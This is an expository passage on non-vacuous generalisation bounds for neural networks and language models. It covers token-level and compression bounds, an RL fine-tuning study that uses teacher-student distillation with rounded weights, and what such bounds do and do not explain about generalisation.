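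To get useful numbers, researchers usually have to change how they train networks. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) notes that the best bounds for image classification rely on heavily altered training procedures. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. These covered models with more than 800 million parameters and improved as the models grew, but the 2024 paper points out that they held only for compressed variants of GPT-2 that produced ungrammatical text. The 2024 paper treats each token (a word or part of a word) as a data point instead of each document. This makes the sample much larger, and the resulting bounds extend to models with 70 billion parameters.

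A bound for a language model can be non-vacuous and still be far above the measured loss. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the number of sparse features that a model uses, which also avoids counting parameters. For GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.84 bits per token, compared with a measured loss of 7.37 and a loss of 15.62 from guessing uniformly among all tokens. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, the measured loss is 6.43 and the loss from guessing is 17.97. These bounds use a calibration set of 200,000. With 32,000, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous.

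Much tighter results are possible when a model only needs fine-tuning. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, took the language model Qwen3.5-4B and trained it on tasks whose answers a program can check. The description has to cover only the change to the model, because the base model was fixed beforehand. They keep this change small in three steps:

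1. Train a "teacher" with a standard fine-tuning method that adjusts many numbers.
2. Train a "student" to imitate it while adjusting far fewer numbers.
3. Round each of the student's numbers to one of five levels.

The student's change was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy. Without the teacher, the bound was 15 per cent worse on average.

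A language model picks its tokens at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Zhu and colleagues therefore draw the random numbers in advance. They add suitable noise to every token's score and pick the token with the highest result. Each token has the same probability of being picked as before, but the answer is now a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model. They then average over 64 answers to each of 4,096 prompts.

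The four tasks were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, and each had between 438,908 and 2.5 million training prompts. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 per cent of the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 per cent above the base model's. For mathematics, the formula implies a description of less than a kilobyte.

This guarantee covers the rounded student but not the teacher, and it applies only to new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. The theorem requires that the base model not depend on those training prompts. Zhu and colleagues built their data sets largely from published collections, so some of the prompts may have been in the base model's training data, which would weaken the guarantee.

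### Certifying and explaining

Held-out data usually give a better guarantee on a network's error than a bound calculated from the training data. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, 10,000 test images were enough to bound the trained network's error to within half a percentage point of the measured value, while the PAC-Bayes bound was off by more than 12 points. Bounds calculated from the training data are therefore most interesting for what they might explain about generalisation.

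Their bound supports a partial explanation based on flatness. They found a large region of weights with low training error, and the trained weights were closer to its centre than a typical noisy draw. Ordinary training had therefore ended inside a region flat enough to guarantee some generalisation. The bound does not explain why training ends there, and most of the gap between 16 per cent and the observed error remains unexplained.

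The distance from initialisation explains how a very wide network can avoid overfitting if training moves its weights only a little, but not why so little movement is enough to fit the data.

Compression bounds explain less about ordinary training than one might infer from their values. The bound's penalty depends only on the length of the final description, so Zhu and colleagues could use a large teacher to find the student without weakening the guarantee. The result proves that a simple change to the base model solves many new problems, but the teacher might generalise for other reasons. Rounding the weights relies on the network tolerating small changes to them, which is a form of flatness, but the bound doesn't measure that tolerance.

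Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, come closer to an explanation for language models. They study models whose parameter count grows in proportion to the training data, as it does when developers make the best use of a fixed amount of computing. The larger models have a less variable loss and lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded, so the bound on their generalisation gap shrinks with size. Finzi and colleagues argue that rounding harms larger models less because the rate at which a model takes in new information grows more slowly than its capacity.
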